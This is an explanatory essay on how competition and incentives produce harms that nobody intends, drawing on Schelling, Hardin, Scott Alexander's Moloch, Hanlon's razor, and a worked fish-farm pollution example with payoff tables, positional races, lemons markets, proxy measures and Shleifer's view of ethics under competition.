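# Systemic evil without villains: how competition can cause harm that nobody intends

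## What does it mean for a harm to have no villain?

People who compete, or who merely share a road, can produce a result that all of them dislike and none of them intended. Platt's *Social Traps*, from the early 1970s, retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. On a summer Sunday evening, thousands of cars are returning from Cape Cod on a two-lane road when a mattress falls off a station wagon into the northbound lane. Each driver waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic to steer around it, and the queue grows for miles. Drivers far back don't know what the trouble is. Drivers at the front have already lost so much time that they refuse to lose more by getting out to move the mattress, which might also be dangerous. Drivers who have passed it no longer have a reason to move it. So the mattress generally stays where it is, although everyone in the queue wants it gone.

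Three terms from economics and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices) help describe these situations. An *incentive* is whatever a person or organisation stands to gain or lose by an act, such as the time the driver at the mattress would lose by stopping. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the actor, such as the delay to the cars behind. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. Calling something an equilibrium does not imply approval. Schelling illustrates this in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), extracted in rcjames15's *Thomas C. Schelling*, with a hanged man whose body reaches equilibrium when it stops swinging, though nobody would insist that the man is all right.

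In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each actor does better by defecting (breaking ranks for its own benefit) whatever the others do, yet all do worse when all defect than when none do. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a reward for informing on the other. In a *multipolar trap*, competitors who give up some shared value gain on those who keep it, until nobody keeps it. Clothing makers are in such a trap when they would like to pay decent wages but lose customers to makers who don't.

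For harms of this kind, *incentive alignment* means that many actors are all rewarded for doing the same harmful thing. Economists more often use the phrase for something welcome, such as a pay scheme that gives a manager the same interests as the owners. It is also unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values.

### From the invisible hand to Moloch

The best-known statement about unintended results concerns a beneficial one. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a merchant who invests at home because his capital is safer there, and who puts it wherever it will earn the most. The merchant thinks only of his own gain, yet he is "led by an invisible hand" to serve the public. In the longer passage that Landow reprints, Smith says that the merchant "frequently", not always, does more for society this way than when he sets out to help it. Wight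 counts three invisible hands in Smith's writings, and the other two concern superstition in early belief systems and the way wealth trickles down. Smith was therefore not laying down a general law that selfishness is good for everyone. He did show that people can jointly bring about results they don't intend. Later writers turned this point round, since such results can harm the public as well as benefit it.

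In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton took up the general question of why deliberate acts so often have results that the actor did not foresee. Ignorance and error account for many of these results. Another cause is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so badly that they never consider the later ones. But competitors often foresee the harm clearly and carry on, and these causes don't explain such cases.

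In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small share of the damage from overgrazing, which falls on all the herdsmen. So he keeps adding animals. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Platt contrasted this with the mattress, which a single volunteer can clear from the road. One or two herdsmen who keep their cows at home will not save the grass, because the rest go on grazing theirs. No herdsman does anything wrong in itself, since the same behaviour would be harmless if there were fewer herdsmen.

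Hardin later qualified the argument. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, he wrote that it is the *unmanaged* commons that ends in ruin, and he described the decline in two stages. First, a single "nonangel" pursues his own interest and gains an advantage at the others' expense. Then the angels notice that they are losing out, and some of them stop behaving like angels. This complicates the phrase "without villains", because an unscrupulous actor may well start the harm that decent people may go on to complete. Anyone who looks for a culprit later will find many people doing much the same thing.

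Schelling showed how little selfishness the process needs. In his 1971 essay *The Ecology of Micromotives*, he catalogued several dozen such situations, some of which Platt retells. In one, red and green people stand at random on a chessboard and occasionally move. A mild preference for neighbours of one's own colour is enough to segregate the board sharply and quickly. In another, some travellers switch from the train to the car, the railway deteriorates, more travellers switch, and eventually everyone sits in traffic wishing for the train. Schelling concluded that some severe problems come "not from the evil of people, but from their helplessness as individuals". He immediately added that callous and even malicious waste and vandalism also exist.

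A more recent version of the idea, and the one that circulates most widely among people who worry about technology, comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) groups fourteen examples, from arms races to science journals, under the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Allen Ginsberg had made Moloch a symbol of modern civilisation in his poem *Howl*. Alexander argues that in any competition for one thing, a chance eventually arises to gain an edge by sacrificing something else. Competitors who refuse to do so fall behind those who do. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, the rivals are about where they started relative to each other, but they have lost what they gave up.

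Alexander's most extreme case is a thought experiment about a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. All the citizens hate the arrangement, but it persists because each expects the others to enforce it. Alexander admits that the example is contrived, but it shows that the victims and perpetrators of a very large, entirely man-made harm can be the same people.

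*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay on Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and argues that the outlook improves a good deal if they are only 95 per cent selfish. The objection has some force for small groups, where a little goodwill can get cooperation going, but less for Alexander's example of the garment factory. Its owner may be a kind man who would like to pay his workers more, but cheaper rivals would put him out of business if he did. How often real competition is that severe is an empirical question, and the answer varies by industry. Alexander's own list includes several examples in which competition is too weak to ruin anyone and merely keeps a bad arrangement in place.

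### Malice, incompetence and incentives

There are broadly three ways to explain a serious harm. *Malice* means that someone wanted the harm, or knowingly accepted it for gain. *Incompetence* means that someone failed at what they were trying to do. The *incentive* explanation is that each person competently did what was in their own interest.

Alexander's example of fish farms polluting a lake shows the difference. An owner who dumps waste at night to save on disposal, knowing it will poison the village downstream, acts with malice. Owners who all buy filters but install them wrongly are incompetent. If the filters work but are expensive, and any single farm's waste makes little difference to the lake, an owner who buys one pays the full price and gets only a small part of the benefit. So nobody buys one, and the lake becomes polluted even though no owner intended harm or made a mistake.

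Popular advice on choosing between explanations usually leaves out the last of these. Hanlon's razor is the rule "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." The name appeared in a 1980 collection of jokes about Murphy's law. Many accounts credit Robert J. Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania, although according to Wikipedia's *Hanlon's razor* the book gives no indication of who Hanlon was. Goethe made a similar point in 1774, when he wrote that misunderstanding and lethargy perhaps do more wrong in the world than deceit and malice. Cook (2011), in *Hanlon's razor says*, applied the rule to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and argued that many accusations of corporate evil are really frustration with corporate stupidity.

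There is decent evidence for the worry behind the razor. *Hanlon's Razor* (Ballantyne and Ditto, 2021) reviews psychological research on how people explain conduct they dislike. People tend to attribute self-interest and other bad motives to their opponents, and do so more strongly the more they care about the issue. When they know that someone has both good and bad motives, they tend to think the person acted on the bad one. The "side-effect effect" is the finding most relevant to harm without villains. People often judge an act with an unintended bad consequence to be more intentional than an identical act with an unintended good one. People who see a spoiled lake or a ruined pasture are therefore inclined to think someone intended the damage, whether or not anyone did.

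That does not make stupidity the right alternative. Ballantyne and Ditto point out that the razor would improve judgement in general only if stupidity were a more common cause than malice, and they see no good reason to believe it is. Douglas Hubbard, who writes on risk management, had already proposed what he calls a clumsier but more accurate corollary in *The "Four Horsemen" of Risk Management*, a chapter of his book *The Failure of Risk Management*. His corollary is that we should blame neither malice nor stupidity when the cause could be fairly rational people who each respond to incentives within a complicated system. Hubbard had in mind the search for culprits that follows every disaster, including the market turmoil that began in 2008. Stories of conspiracy, greed or stupidity are easy to produce and accept, but people acting in their own interest, without coordinating, can bring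 about results that look to some like proof of a conspiracy.

Hubbard's corollary fills a gap left by "malice" and "stupidity", even as Ballantyne and Ditto broadly define them. Their "malice" includes unwarranted self-interest, and their "stupidity" includes circumstances that lead a person into error despite flawless reasoning. A fish farmer who declines to buy a filter could be called malicious for looking after himself or, at a stretch, stupid for being in a bad situation, but neither label is a guide to what should be done about the lake. Dismissing or training him would not help, but a charge on waste might.

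Still, it is easy to show that incentives can explain a harm. Almost any act benefits somebody, so a determined reader of Hubbard could find an incentive behind every crime. The incentive explanation is useful only if it leads us to expect something that the other two do not.

### Four signs that separate the explanations

Outsiders can rarely inspect motives. They can often see who did what, when it stopped, and whether anybody tried to hide it.

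| Question | If the cause is malice | If the cause is incompetence | If the cause is incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour appear across rivals with different leaders? | Mostly where the culprit is in charge | Patchily, with different errors in different places | Yes, wherever rivals face the same rewards |
| Does it survive a change of staff? | Usually not, once the culprit leaves | Not if abler people take over | Yes |
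| Does it change when the rewards change? | Not if someone wants the harm for its own sake; yes if the motive is gain | Little, unless the new rewards pay for more care or skill | Yes |
| Did the people involved conceal it? | Often, and from the beginning | Sometimes, after the mistake comes to light | Less often; many will defend it as normal practice |

Each of these signs can mislead. Rivals may behave alike because they have secretly agreed to, as members of a price-fixing cartel do. They may also be making the same mistake because they learned from the same textbook or hired the same consultant. Similar conduct is better evidence that incentives are the cause when the rivals have little else in common.

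Changing the staff is a good test if the new people face the same rewards as the old, but what it can show depends on the kind of trap. When Platt told the mattress story to an Englishman, the man replied that a single Englishman in the queue would have got out and moved it, because the English train their children to take the lead in such cases. Platt was also reminded of a party of students in Utah, mostly Mormons, who drove up an icy mountain road in convoy and stopped all fourteen cars several times to push one that had lost its grip. Both stories are anecdotes, and the Englishman was boasting, but they suggest that where one volunteer can end the harm, it matters who happens to be present. It matters much less on Hardin's pasture, where the grass would still disappear if one herdsman were replaced by someone selfless.

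The most direct way to test whether incentives explain a harm is to change the rewards. If a tax, a ban or a new pay scheme alters people's behaviour while their characters and abilities stay the same, then neither spite nor lack of skill is likely to have been the main cause. Greed is harder to rule out, because a person who knowingly hurts others for money will also stop when the money stops. The test therefore cannot distinguish people who were callous from people who had little choice.

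Concealment helps with that last distinction. Falsified records and secret instructions suggest that the people responsible knew others would object, and that they had enough freedom of action to have something to hide. A cover-up that begins before the harm suggests they knew about it in advance, whereas one that begins afterwards could just as well come from embarrassment over a mistake. The absence of concealment proves less than it seems to, because a practice can be common knowledge within a trade but unknown to its customers.

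### Why the explanations mix

Real cases seldom fit a single category. Ballantyne and Ditto give the example of President Nixon directing aides to break into the office of whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist to find damaging material about Ellsberg. The order was plausibly both wicked and stupid. Incentives and malice can also combine, usually through promotion.

The blogger bshlgrs describes how this might work. Organisations need decision-makers who will do whatever is rewarded, which favours people who do not mind hurting others or who can switch off their morals at work. Subordinates then imitate the people above them. Middle managers concentrate on a target set by their superiors, who need not learn how the managers reach it. In the blogger's experience, company founders seem self-deluding and intent on making a number go up, but seldom ruthless. The blogger relies on reasoning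 and personal impressions rather than data, and acknowledges that most companies are far from ruthlessly efficient.

For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American corporations about how they decided what was right at work. Many went by what their boss wanted. Bosses tended to take the credit and leave awkward details to their subordinates. A manager could improve a plant's figures by skimping on maintenance, win promotion on those figures, and move on before the equipment failed, leaving a successor to take the blame. Interviews at a few firms cannot show how common this is, but they show how it can happen without anyone setting out to do damage. They also show why two of the four signs need to be interpreted with care. Bad conduct may survive a change of staff because each round of promotions selects the same sort of person, in which case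 the organisation has culprits as well as bad incentives. And senior people have little to conceal if they have arranged not to know.

Hanlon's razor is a charitable rule, and Ballantyne and Ditto warn that bad actors can exploit anyone who follows it. They sum up the tactic in a cynical maxim: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." People who use it accept some damage to their reputation for competence to protect their reputation for decency. Blaming incentives is an even more comfortable excuse because it damages neither. An executive who says that the market left no choice comes across as able, realistic and even a little regretful. The statement may be true, but whether it would then excuse the executive is a separate moral question.

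A company may say it does harm only because its rivals would otherwise overtake it. One way to check this is to see how it responds when someone proposes a limit that would bind all the competitors. If the company is telling the truth, it has a reason to support the limit. It may still oppose the limit in good faith, because it doubts that anyone will enforce it or expects it to cost the company more than its rivals. But a company that fights every version of the limit, including those that would cost its rivals just as much, probably prefers things as they are.

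## How can reasonable choices add up to an outcome nobody wants?

Alexander gives figures for his polluted lake example in the *Non-Libertarian FAQ* (written around 2012 and reposted in 2017), a critique of the belief that free markets always do better than governments. We can use these figures to work out exactly when sensible people will harm themselves as a group.

A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each belongs to a different company. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If nobody runs a filter, pollution costs each farm $1,000 a month and nobody earns anything. If everybody runs one, each farm earns $700 a month.

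Then a farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999. The other 999 farmers still pay for their filters and lose $1 each to Steve's waste, so they each earn $699. They notice how well Steve is doing and start to disconnect their own filters.

| Farms not filtering | Monthly profit of a farm that doesn't filter | Monthly profit of a farm that does | Profit of the whole lake |
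|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farmer who disconnects a filter saves $300 and makes their own water $1 worse, so they gain $299 however many other farmers are polluting. But each disconnected filter costs the farmers as a group $700, which is $1,000 of damage less the $300 saved. Until 300 farms have stopped filtering, the polluters earn more than they did when everybody filtered. Past that point even the polluters earn less than before, but a farmer who reconnects alone loses another $299.

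### The condition for a trap

The trap exists when restraint costs an actor more than the harm it would otherwise do to itself, but less than the harm it would do to everyone, itself included. On the lake, a filter costs $300 a month, while one farmer's unfiltered waste does $1 of harm to that farmer and $1,000 to all the farmers combined. If a filter cost 50 cents a month, every farmer would run one for selfish reasons. If it cost $1,200, the lake would stay polluted, but the farmers would be right to do without filters because they would cost more than the pollution.

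The number of farms also matters. On a lake with 200 farms, each farm's waste does only $200 of damage in total, so the farmers each earn $800 without filters and $700 with them. Leaving the filters off makes the farmers worse off as a group only when there are more than 300 farms. Hardin similarly remarked that the herdsmen's behaviour would be harmless if there were fewer of them. Ownership matters for a similar reason. A company that owned 400 of the thousand farms would save itself $400 with each $300 filter, so it would filter all its own waste even if nobody else did.

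The condition assumes that the farmers are identical and care only about money. A farmer who would pay $300 a month for a clear conscience is not in the trap. It also counts only harm to the farmers. If a village downstream drinks the water, the total harm is larger than $1,000, and a filter may be worth having at a price that the farmers would all reject.

In Alexander's story, Steve tries to get the farmers to agree to filter after 400 farms have disconnected their filters and his own profit has fallen to $600. Everyone signs his Filter Pact except Mike, who then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the pact falls apart. Each farmer has some reason to sign, but would earn more by staying out while the others signed. A pact that took effect only if all thousand signed would work better, because Mike's refusal would leave him with a polluted lake. But it would also let any one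 farmer block the pact, and somebody would still have to check the filters afterwards.

Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. In *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016), a blogger's selection from the economist's response, Friedman replies that people who act rationally as individuals can still get irrational results as a group under a government. For example, a voter who spends her weekends studying fishery policy gives up all that time herself but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. This is a fair objection to treating government as an automatic solution, but it doesn't solve the farmers' problem. Alexander can also point to the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where by his account fishermen worried about the warnings but expected competitors to catch whatever they left in the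 sea.

### When trust would be enough

Some bad arrangements persist because nobody gains by being the only one to change. AI Alignment Forum's *Moloch* recommends *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about why societies leave fixable problems unfixed, for a fuller treatment. Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups: decision-makers would gain little from fixing the problem, they can't get trustworthy information about it, or everyone is stuck in an equilibrium that nobody can escape by acting alone.

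Yudkowsky uses the classified-advertising site Craigslist as one illustration of the last group. Suppose a better site opens, and every buyer and seller would be happier there. The first seller to move would find no buyers, and the first buyer would find nothing for sale, so both stay on Craigslist. Unlike Steve, nobody would want to go back once everyone had moved. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which restraint (here, moving) is each actor's best choice if and only if that actor expects the others to do the same.

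The country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks, from Alexander's essay on Moloch, is in a trap of this kind. Nintil suggests how it might end. Someone tells their family over dinner that the system is nonsense, and the relatives agree and don't kill the speaker, because they are family. Each of them then talks to a few friends, until it is widely known that many people object and nobody expects the rule to be enforced. This is a plausible way out of an assurance game, where people need only learn what the others will do. It would do little for the lake, because Steve would still be $299 better off disconnecting his filter even if he knew that all his neighbours would filter.

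### Competing for rank

In *positional competition*, people compete for rank, so one person can move up only if another moves down. Suppose two young lawyers want the same promotion, which is worth $100,000 to each of them. If they work the same hours, each has an even chance, worth $50,000. Working every evening costs a lawyer $20,000 in lost time but guarantees the promotion if the rival goes home. A lawyer who stays late alone therefore nets $80,000, and the other gets nothing. So both stay late, which returns them to an even chance at the one promotion and leaves each with $30,000 instead of $50,000.

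The economist George Akerlof gave an early formal model of this problem in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). Employers in this sort of model can't see which workers are able or keen, so workers sort themselves by the pace they accept. Good workers accept a faster pace than they would like because at a slower one they would be grouped with weaker workers and paid like them. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found the same pattern in large American law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants colleagues who are inclined to work very hard. They can't observe that inclination, so they look at an associate's record of billable hours (the hours charged to clients). Associates who would prefer shorter weeks therefore work long ones to seem inclined to work hard.

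Scientists applying for grants are in much the same position, according to the AI Alignment Forum page. Each spends more time on applications to keep up with the others, so they all lose research time without increasing the total funding they receive. If they agreed to cap the hours they spend on applications, each would have a reason to break the agreement.

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, extended the argument from careers to ordinary spending. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers to choose between two worlds. In one, they have a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the other, they have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reports, choose the smaller house that is bigger than the neighbours'. He then offers a choice between four weeks' holiday where others get six and two weeks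 where others get one. This time most people choose the four weeks. People who care more about rank in houses than in holidays will work extra weeks to buy bigger houses, but when they all do this, nobody's rank changes.

Frank's argument depends on the difference between the two answers. If people cared about rank equally in everything, the pain of having less leisure than the neighbours would cancel the pleasure of having a bigger house, and the race would never start. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, collects surveys that bear on this. A random sample of Swedes cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, and less about how their leisure and car safety compared. In another survey, people cared more about their rank in houses and cars than in holidays and insurance, but they cared considerably about their rank in all four. The difference seems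 to be real, though it is smaller than Frank's thought experiment suggests.

Frank argues that a middle-income family has to match what its community spends on housing or send its children to below-average schools, even if it doesn't care what the neighbours own. He also points out that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that standard theories predicted from the growth in incomes. In his view, bigger houses at the top changed what people just below considered acceptable, and so on down the income scale. This fits the figures, but cheap credit or changing tastes could also help explain them.

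Positional competition does harm when the prize is fixed, competing for it is burdensome and the effort produces little that anyone else wants. If the effort does produce something others want, the same long hours may be worthwhile. Barlevy and Neal (2017) argue in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* that this is the case in law, consulting and investment banking. A good partner in such a firm is worth far more than a merely competent one, and nobody, including the recruits, knows at the start who will make a good partner. Giving new associates a great many tasks reveals this sooner, and dismissing those who fail makes room to try out others. Barlevy and Neal support this with data on lawyers with about ten years' experience, who cut their hours sharply when they leave private practice or the partnership track, even though their hourly pay often rises. That drop is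 consistent with firms using long hours to identify good partners, but also with lawyers working long hours only to compete for promotion and being relieved to stop.

If the long hours are a race, a limit on everyone's hours would end it without changing who wins, as would a less demanding way of judging recruits. In the example of the two lawyers, the race would also end if each valued the lost evenings at more than $50,000, because neither would then do the extra work.

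### Selection without a change of mind

The fish farmers and the lawyers all respond to incentives, but selection can produce the same result even if nobody does. Suppose there are a hundred clothing makers of equal size, of which ninety pay decent wages and ten don't, and no owner ever changes policy. The ten have lower costs, so they sell more cheaply and put their profits into new factories. They grow by 20 per cent a year while the ninety stay the same size. After ten years the low payers have about 41 per cent of the market, and after twenty about 81 per cent. A visitor who saw the industry at both dates might conclude that its owners had become greedier, even though none of them had changed how they paid their workers.

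Investors can have the same effect as customers. If a scrupulous company pays a lower return, savers who look only at returns will put their money elsewhere, and the company will find it harder to borrow and expand. Alexander compares competition among companies to evolution, because companies that attract customers survive and inspire imitators while the others go bankrupt.

For selection to work in this way, firms must differ, the scruple must cost enough to slow growth, and conditions must stay the same long enough for the differences to build up. Customers who would pay more for decently made clothes could stop this selection. But Alexander's FAQ explains why an angry public may fail to do so, in a trap much like the farmers'. In its example, Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who each pay $100 a year, and its only rival charges $150. The company does something appalling that earns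 it $10 million and offends every customer. A customer who leaves pays an extra $50 and costs the company $100, which is too little to change anything. The boycott works only if more than 100,000 people join, and if that many are going to join anyway, the next person may as well stay and save the $50.

Nintil objects to the comparison with evolution because people who run companies, unlike species, can look ahead, copy one another and adjust before a resource runs out. Workers also have preferences, so a firm that offers exhausting jobs eventually runs short of people willing to take them and must improve the jobs or stop growing. Foresight, copying and workers' preferences all limit selection, but copying can also speed it up. Companies can copy their rivals' wage cuts as well as their good ideas, so the cuts can spread without the twenty years it might take for higher-paying firms to go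 bankrupt.

### Hidden quality

Suppose buyers would pay $10,000 for a sound used car and $4,000 for a bad one, a "lemon", but can't tell them apart. Half the cars are lemons, so a car picked at random is worth $7,000 to buyers on average. Owners of sound cars won't sell for less than $8,000, so they keep them. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price drops to $4,000. Buyers and owners of sound cars would both have gained from trading at a price between $8,000 and $10,000, but those trades don't happen. Akerlof published this argument in 1970 as "The Market for 'Lemons'". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, economists had assumed until the 1970s that markets for information work like other markets, with people buying as much information as is worth having.

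Competition especially hurts decent sellers when buyers can't see differences in quality. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) quotes an example of Alexander's in which coffee growers discover a pesticide that increases their yield but makes customers ill. The customers don't know about it, and the government hasn't yet regulated it. A grower who refuses the pesticide has higher costs and can't show that the beans are any safer, so refusing wins no extra sales. The pesticide can therefore spread even if no grower wants to make customers ill.

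This mechanism requires sellers to know something that buyers can't check before the sale or punish after it. It also depends on the share of goods that are bad. In the car example, the market survives if at least two-thirds of the cars are sound, because the average car is then worth at least the $8,000 that owners of sound cars want. Warranties, independent inspections and the hope of repeat business all help, since each costs the seller of a lemon more than the seller of a sound car. Sellers of good products often have reason to pay for such proof themselves, but according to the MIT notes, the information that benefits a seller to disclose isn't necessarily what society would want disclosed.

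Akerlof and his fellow economist Robert Shiller later applied similar reasoning to buyers' weaknesses. In their book *Phishing for Phools* (2015), they describe a *phishing equilibrium*, in which sellers take every profitable chance to exploit people's mistakes. They compare it to supermarket queues, which are all about the same length because shoppers quickly join any that is shorter. Suppose two cafés are bidding for a space in a railway station, where commuters mean to eat lightly but buy a pastry when they smell one. The café that puts its oven by the door will sell more, so it can offer a higher rent and win the lease, even if the other café's owner has more respect for the commuters' good intentions.

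This kind of equilibrium requires buyers who make predictable mistakes that go uncorrected, and rivals who are free to enter the market. It weakens when people learn from experience or find ways to restrict their own future choices. Not every buyer's mistake makes society poorer. *Lemons & Loons* (Perri, 2016) examined several markets with hidden quality and found that naive behaviour sometimes has opposite effects on the naive and on society. In the used-car example, buyers who foolishly offered $8,500 for any car would lose $1,500 on average, but the sound cars would also go to people who value them more than their current owners do.

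### Rewarding the number

Employers, funders and governments often can't observe the results they want, so they reward a *proxy measure*, a number thought to track those results. In what became known as Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

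Suppose a helpline employee works 480 minutes a day and earns $1 a call. A ten-minute call solves the customer's problem, while a five-minute call solves it half the time. An employee who spends ten minutes on each call takes 48 calls, solves 48 problems and earns $48. One who spends five minutes takes 96 calls, also solves 48 problems, and earns $96. The other 48 customers call back, and the company counts their second calls as further output. By the company's measure, the faster employee is twice as good. If several companies then compete for helpline contracts by offering the lowest price per call, even a manager who understands this can't afford to let the staff take ten minutes.

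Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991, in a model of a worker with several tasks. When the tasks compete for the worker's time and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This was striking because economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk. Another remedy in the model is to split the work, so that one employee does the easily measured tasks and can earn a bonus, while another does the rest for a salary.

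The distortion disappears if the employer can measure everything that matters, or if doing well on the measured task helps with the others. A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of the work without a bonus. Proxies also combine with the other mechanisms. In the law firms Landers and colleagues studied, billable hours are a proxy for willingness to work, and they cause harm because associates compete for rank by billing more of them.

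### When the trap benefits everyone else

One of the most common traps in competition is also one of the most useful, because it lowers prices for customers. Suppose two petrol stations face each other at a crossroads. If both charge high prices, each makes $500 a day. If one cuts its price, it makes $700 and the other makes $100. If both cut, each makes $300. Each station does better by cutting whatever the other does, so both cut, even though both would earn more if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the stations, but drivers benefit from it. They keep the $400 a day that the stations lose between them, and they buy some petrol that they would have gone without at the higher price. The owners could escape the dilemma by agreeing to keep prices high, but they would then be running a cartel.

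Nintil takes a kinder view of such agreements and cites two as proof that competitors can cooperate. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com competed so hard that many PayPal staff worked 100-hour weeks, but in March 2000, with a financial crash looming, the companies agreed to merge as equals. Manufacturers of cathode ray tubes, the glass tubes in old televisions, formed a cartel to wind down their dying industry in an orderly way. Nintil argues that cartels needn't be inefficient, since a new firm could enter and undercut one that overcharged. That depends on how easily new firms can enter, and few would build a cathode ray tube factory to undercut a cartel in a dying industry. The examples show that rivals can escape a trap, but not that their escape is good for outsiders.

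Economists have a precise statement of when competition serves people well. The result holds under these conditions:

- every buyer and seller is too small to influence the price;
- everyone knows what they are buying and selling;
- everything people care about has an owner and a price, so that no cost or benefit falls on outsiders;
- people care about what they themselves have and not about how it compares with what others have.

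Competitive trade then reaches a point where nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. This outcome is *efficient* but not necessarily fair, since it may leave some people with almost nothing.

Most of the mechanisms above break one of these conditions. The farmers' waste has no price, Frank's house buyers care about rank, and the coffee drinkers don't know about the pesticide. A helpline that pays by the call puts no price on solving the caller's problem. Selection is the exception. It is compatible with all four conditions and gives more of the market to whoever does best under them. It removes wasteful firms when prices reflect every cost, but may remove careful firms first when they don't.

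### How much room does competition leave?

Alexander's essay describes competition so intense that people eventually sacrifice everything else they value to stay in it. Mowshowitz replies in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the world plainly doesn't look like that. Coffee doesn't routinely contain poison, and most employers pay more than the minimum wage. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and most communities get most people to contribute. He argues that people who despair are picturing *perfect competition*, in which many sellers offer identical goods, anyone can enter or leave the market, and everyone has complete information. Such competition drives the price down to the cost of making one more unit and leaves sellers no freedom.

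Mowshowitz accepts the logic but denies that the conditions hold. In *Perfect Competition*, the next essay in the series, he says he had already chosen farmers' markets as his main example of very imperfect competition when he searched for a perfectly competitive market and found them given as the first example. Sellers in most trades differ in location, quality, reputation and charm, and each difference gives them a little *slack*, the freedom to do something other than what pays best.

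In the lake example, financial slack lets a farmer act on her principles. A conscientious farmer who keeps her filter on earns $700, less $1 for every farm that has stopped filtering. She could earn $299 more by turning it off, but she stays in business until 700 of her neighbours have stopped. If cheaper fish from elsewhere cut a farm's earnings in clean water from $1,000 to $300, the filter would take everything she makes even in clean water, and she could no longer afford to run it, however conscientious she was. Whether people who can afford to act on their principles do so is a question for experiments and field evidence.

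Mowshowitz's list proves less than he wants it to, since several of the good things on it may exist because governments, courts or inspectors protect them, not because competition is mild. If food-safety law keeps poison out of coffee, the coffee is evidence that people can restrain competitors together. Alexander already accepts this, since he considers coordination the only lasting remedy. The list is better evidence against the idea that ruin is inevitable, or has already arrived, than against the idea that unrestrained competition would cause it.

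Mowshowitz also claims that people give up their values so that others will notice, in organisations where those who visibly sacrifice everything get promoted and support others who do the same. He thinks people seldom do it for a slight gain in efficiency, because there almost never is one. If he is right, the diagnosis would change, because a good part of the harm would come from people who actively favour it. He says he hasn't yet justified this claim, and the two essays offer no evidence for it.

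The reply to Mowshowitz is that slack can shrink. Alexander lists three things besides coordination that hold competition back for now: resources are plentiful, some cruel methods don't work very well, and competitors often have to please customers to win. Each could fade as technology improves, for instance by making the cruel methods efficient. Mowshowitz accepts that many markets drift towards perfect competition if nothing disturbs them, and he adds that some are already worse. In what he calls *super-perfect competition*, too many firms invest heavily in a market because each hopes to dominate it later. They can't easily leave, and they all lose money while they wait for the others to give up. His examples are ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines.

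He argues that the harshest systems tend to be fragile, and that this has saved people in the past. Competitors with no slack stop maintaining their equipment, training successors or raising children, so the next unexpected shock destroys them and lets others start afresh. He therefore worries about attempts to protect large, failing organisations from collapse, which spare people pain in the short run but keep the worst competitors in place. He concedes that shocks might stop coming in a more static and technologically advanced world. He also doesn't expect muddling through to work against a very powerful optimiser such as an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of what people can do, but he treats that as a separate problem that his essays don't cover.

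## Does competition make people behave worse?

A fish farmer needs both money and a conscience to keep running her filter after her neighbours have switched theirs off. Competition might take away the money, so that decent people do harm because they can't afford not to, or it might wear down their consciences until they no longer mind doing harm. The lake gets just as dirty either way, so researchers have to study the people as well as the pollution to tell which has happened.

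### Ethics as something people buy

The economist Andrei Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treats ethical conduct as something business owners buy less of when they are poorer, as most people do with restaurant meals. Suppose one shoe factory starts hiring children, who cost less than adults even after allowing for their slower work, and cuts its prices. Rival owners who employ only adults have to match those prices, so they earn less and become less willing to give up income for ethical reasons. Some hire children too and others close, though nobody has become greedier. Families can put the same pressure on one another, because parents who send a child to work are better able to compete with other parents for food or status.

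By the same argument, competition should spread bad practices that lower a firm's costs. An importer who bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff can undercut an honest importer, who must then bribe as well or lose business. But when an official demands a bribe for a permit that a firm is already entitled to, the bribe raises the firm's costs, so its rivals have no reason to copy it and the firm has a reason to complain. This kind of corruption is still common, and Shleifer suggests that competition for government jobs may explain why. Where senior officials auction off posts, the people who expect to collect the most in bribes can bid the most.

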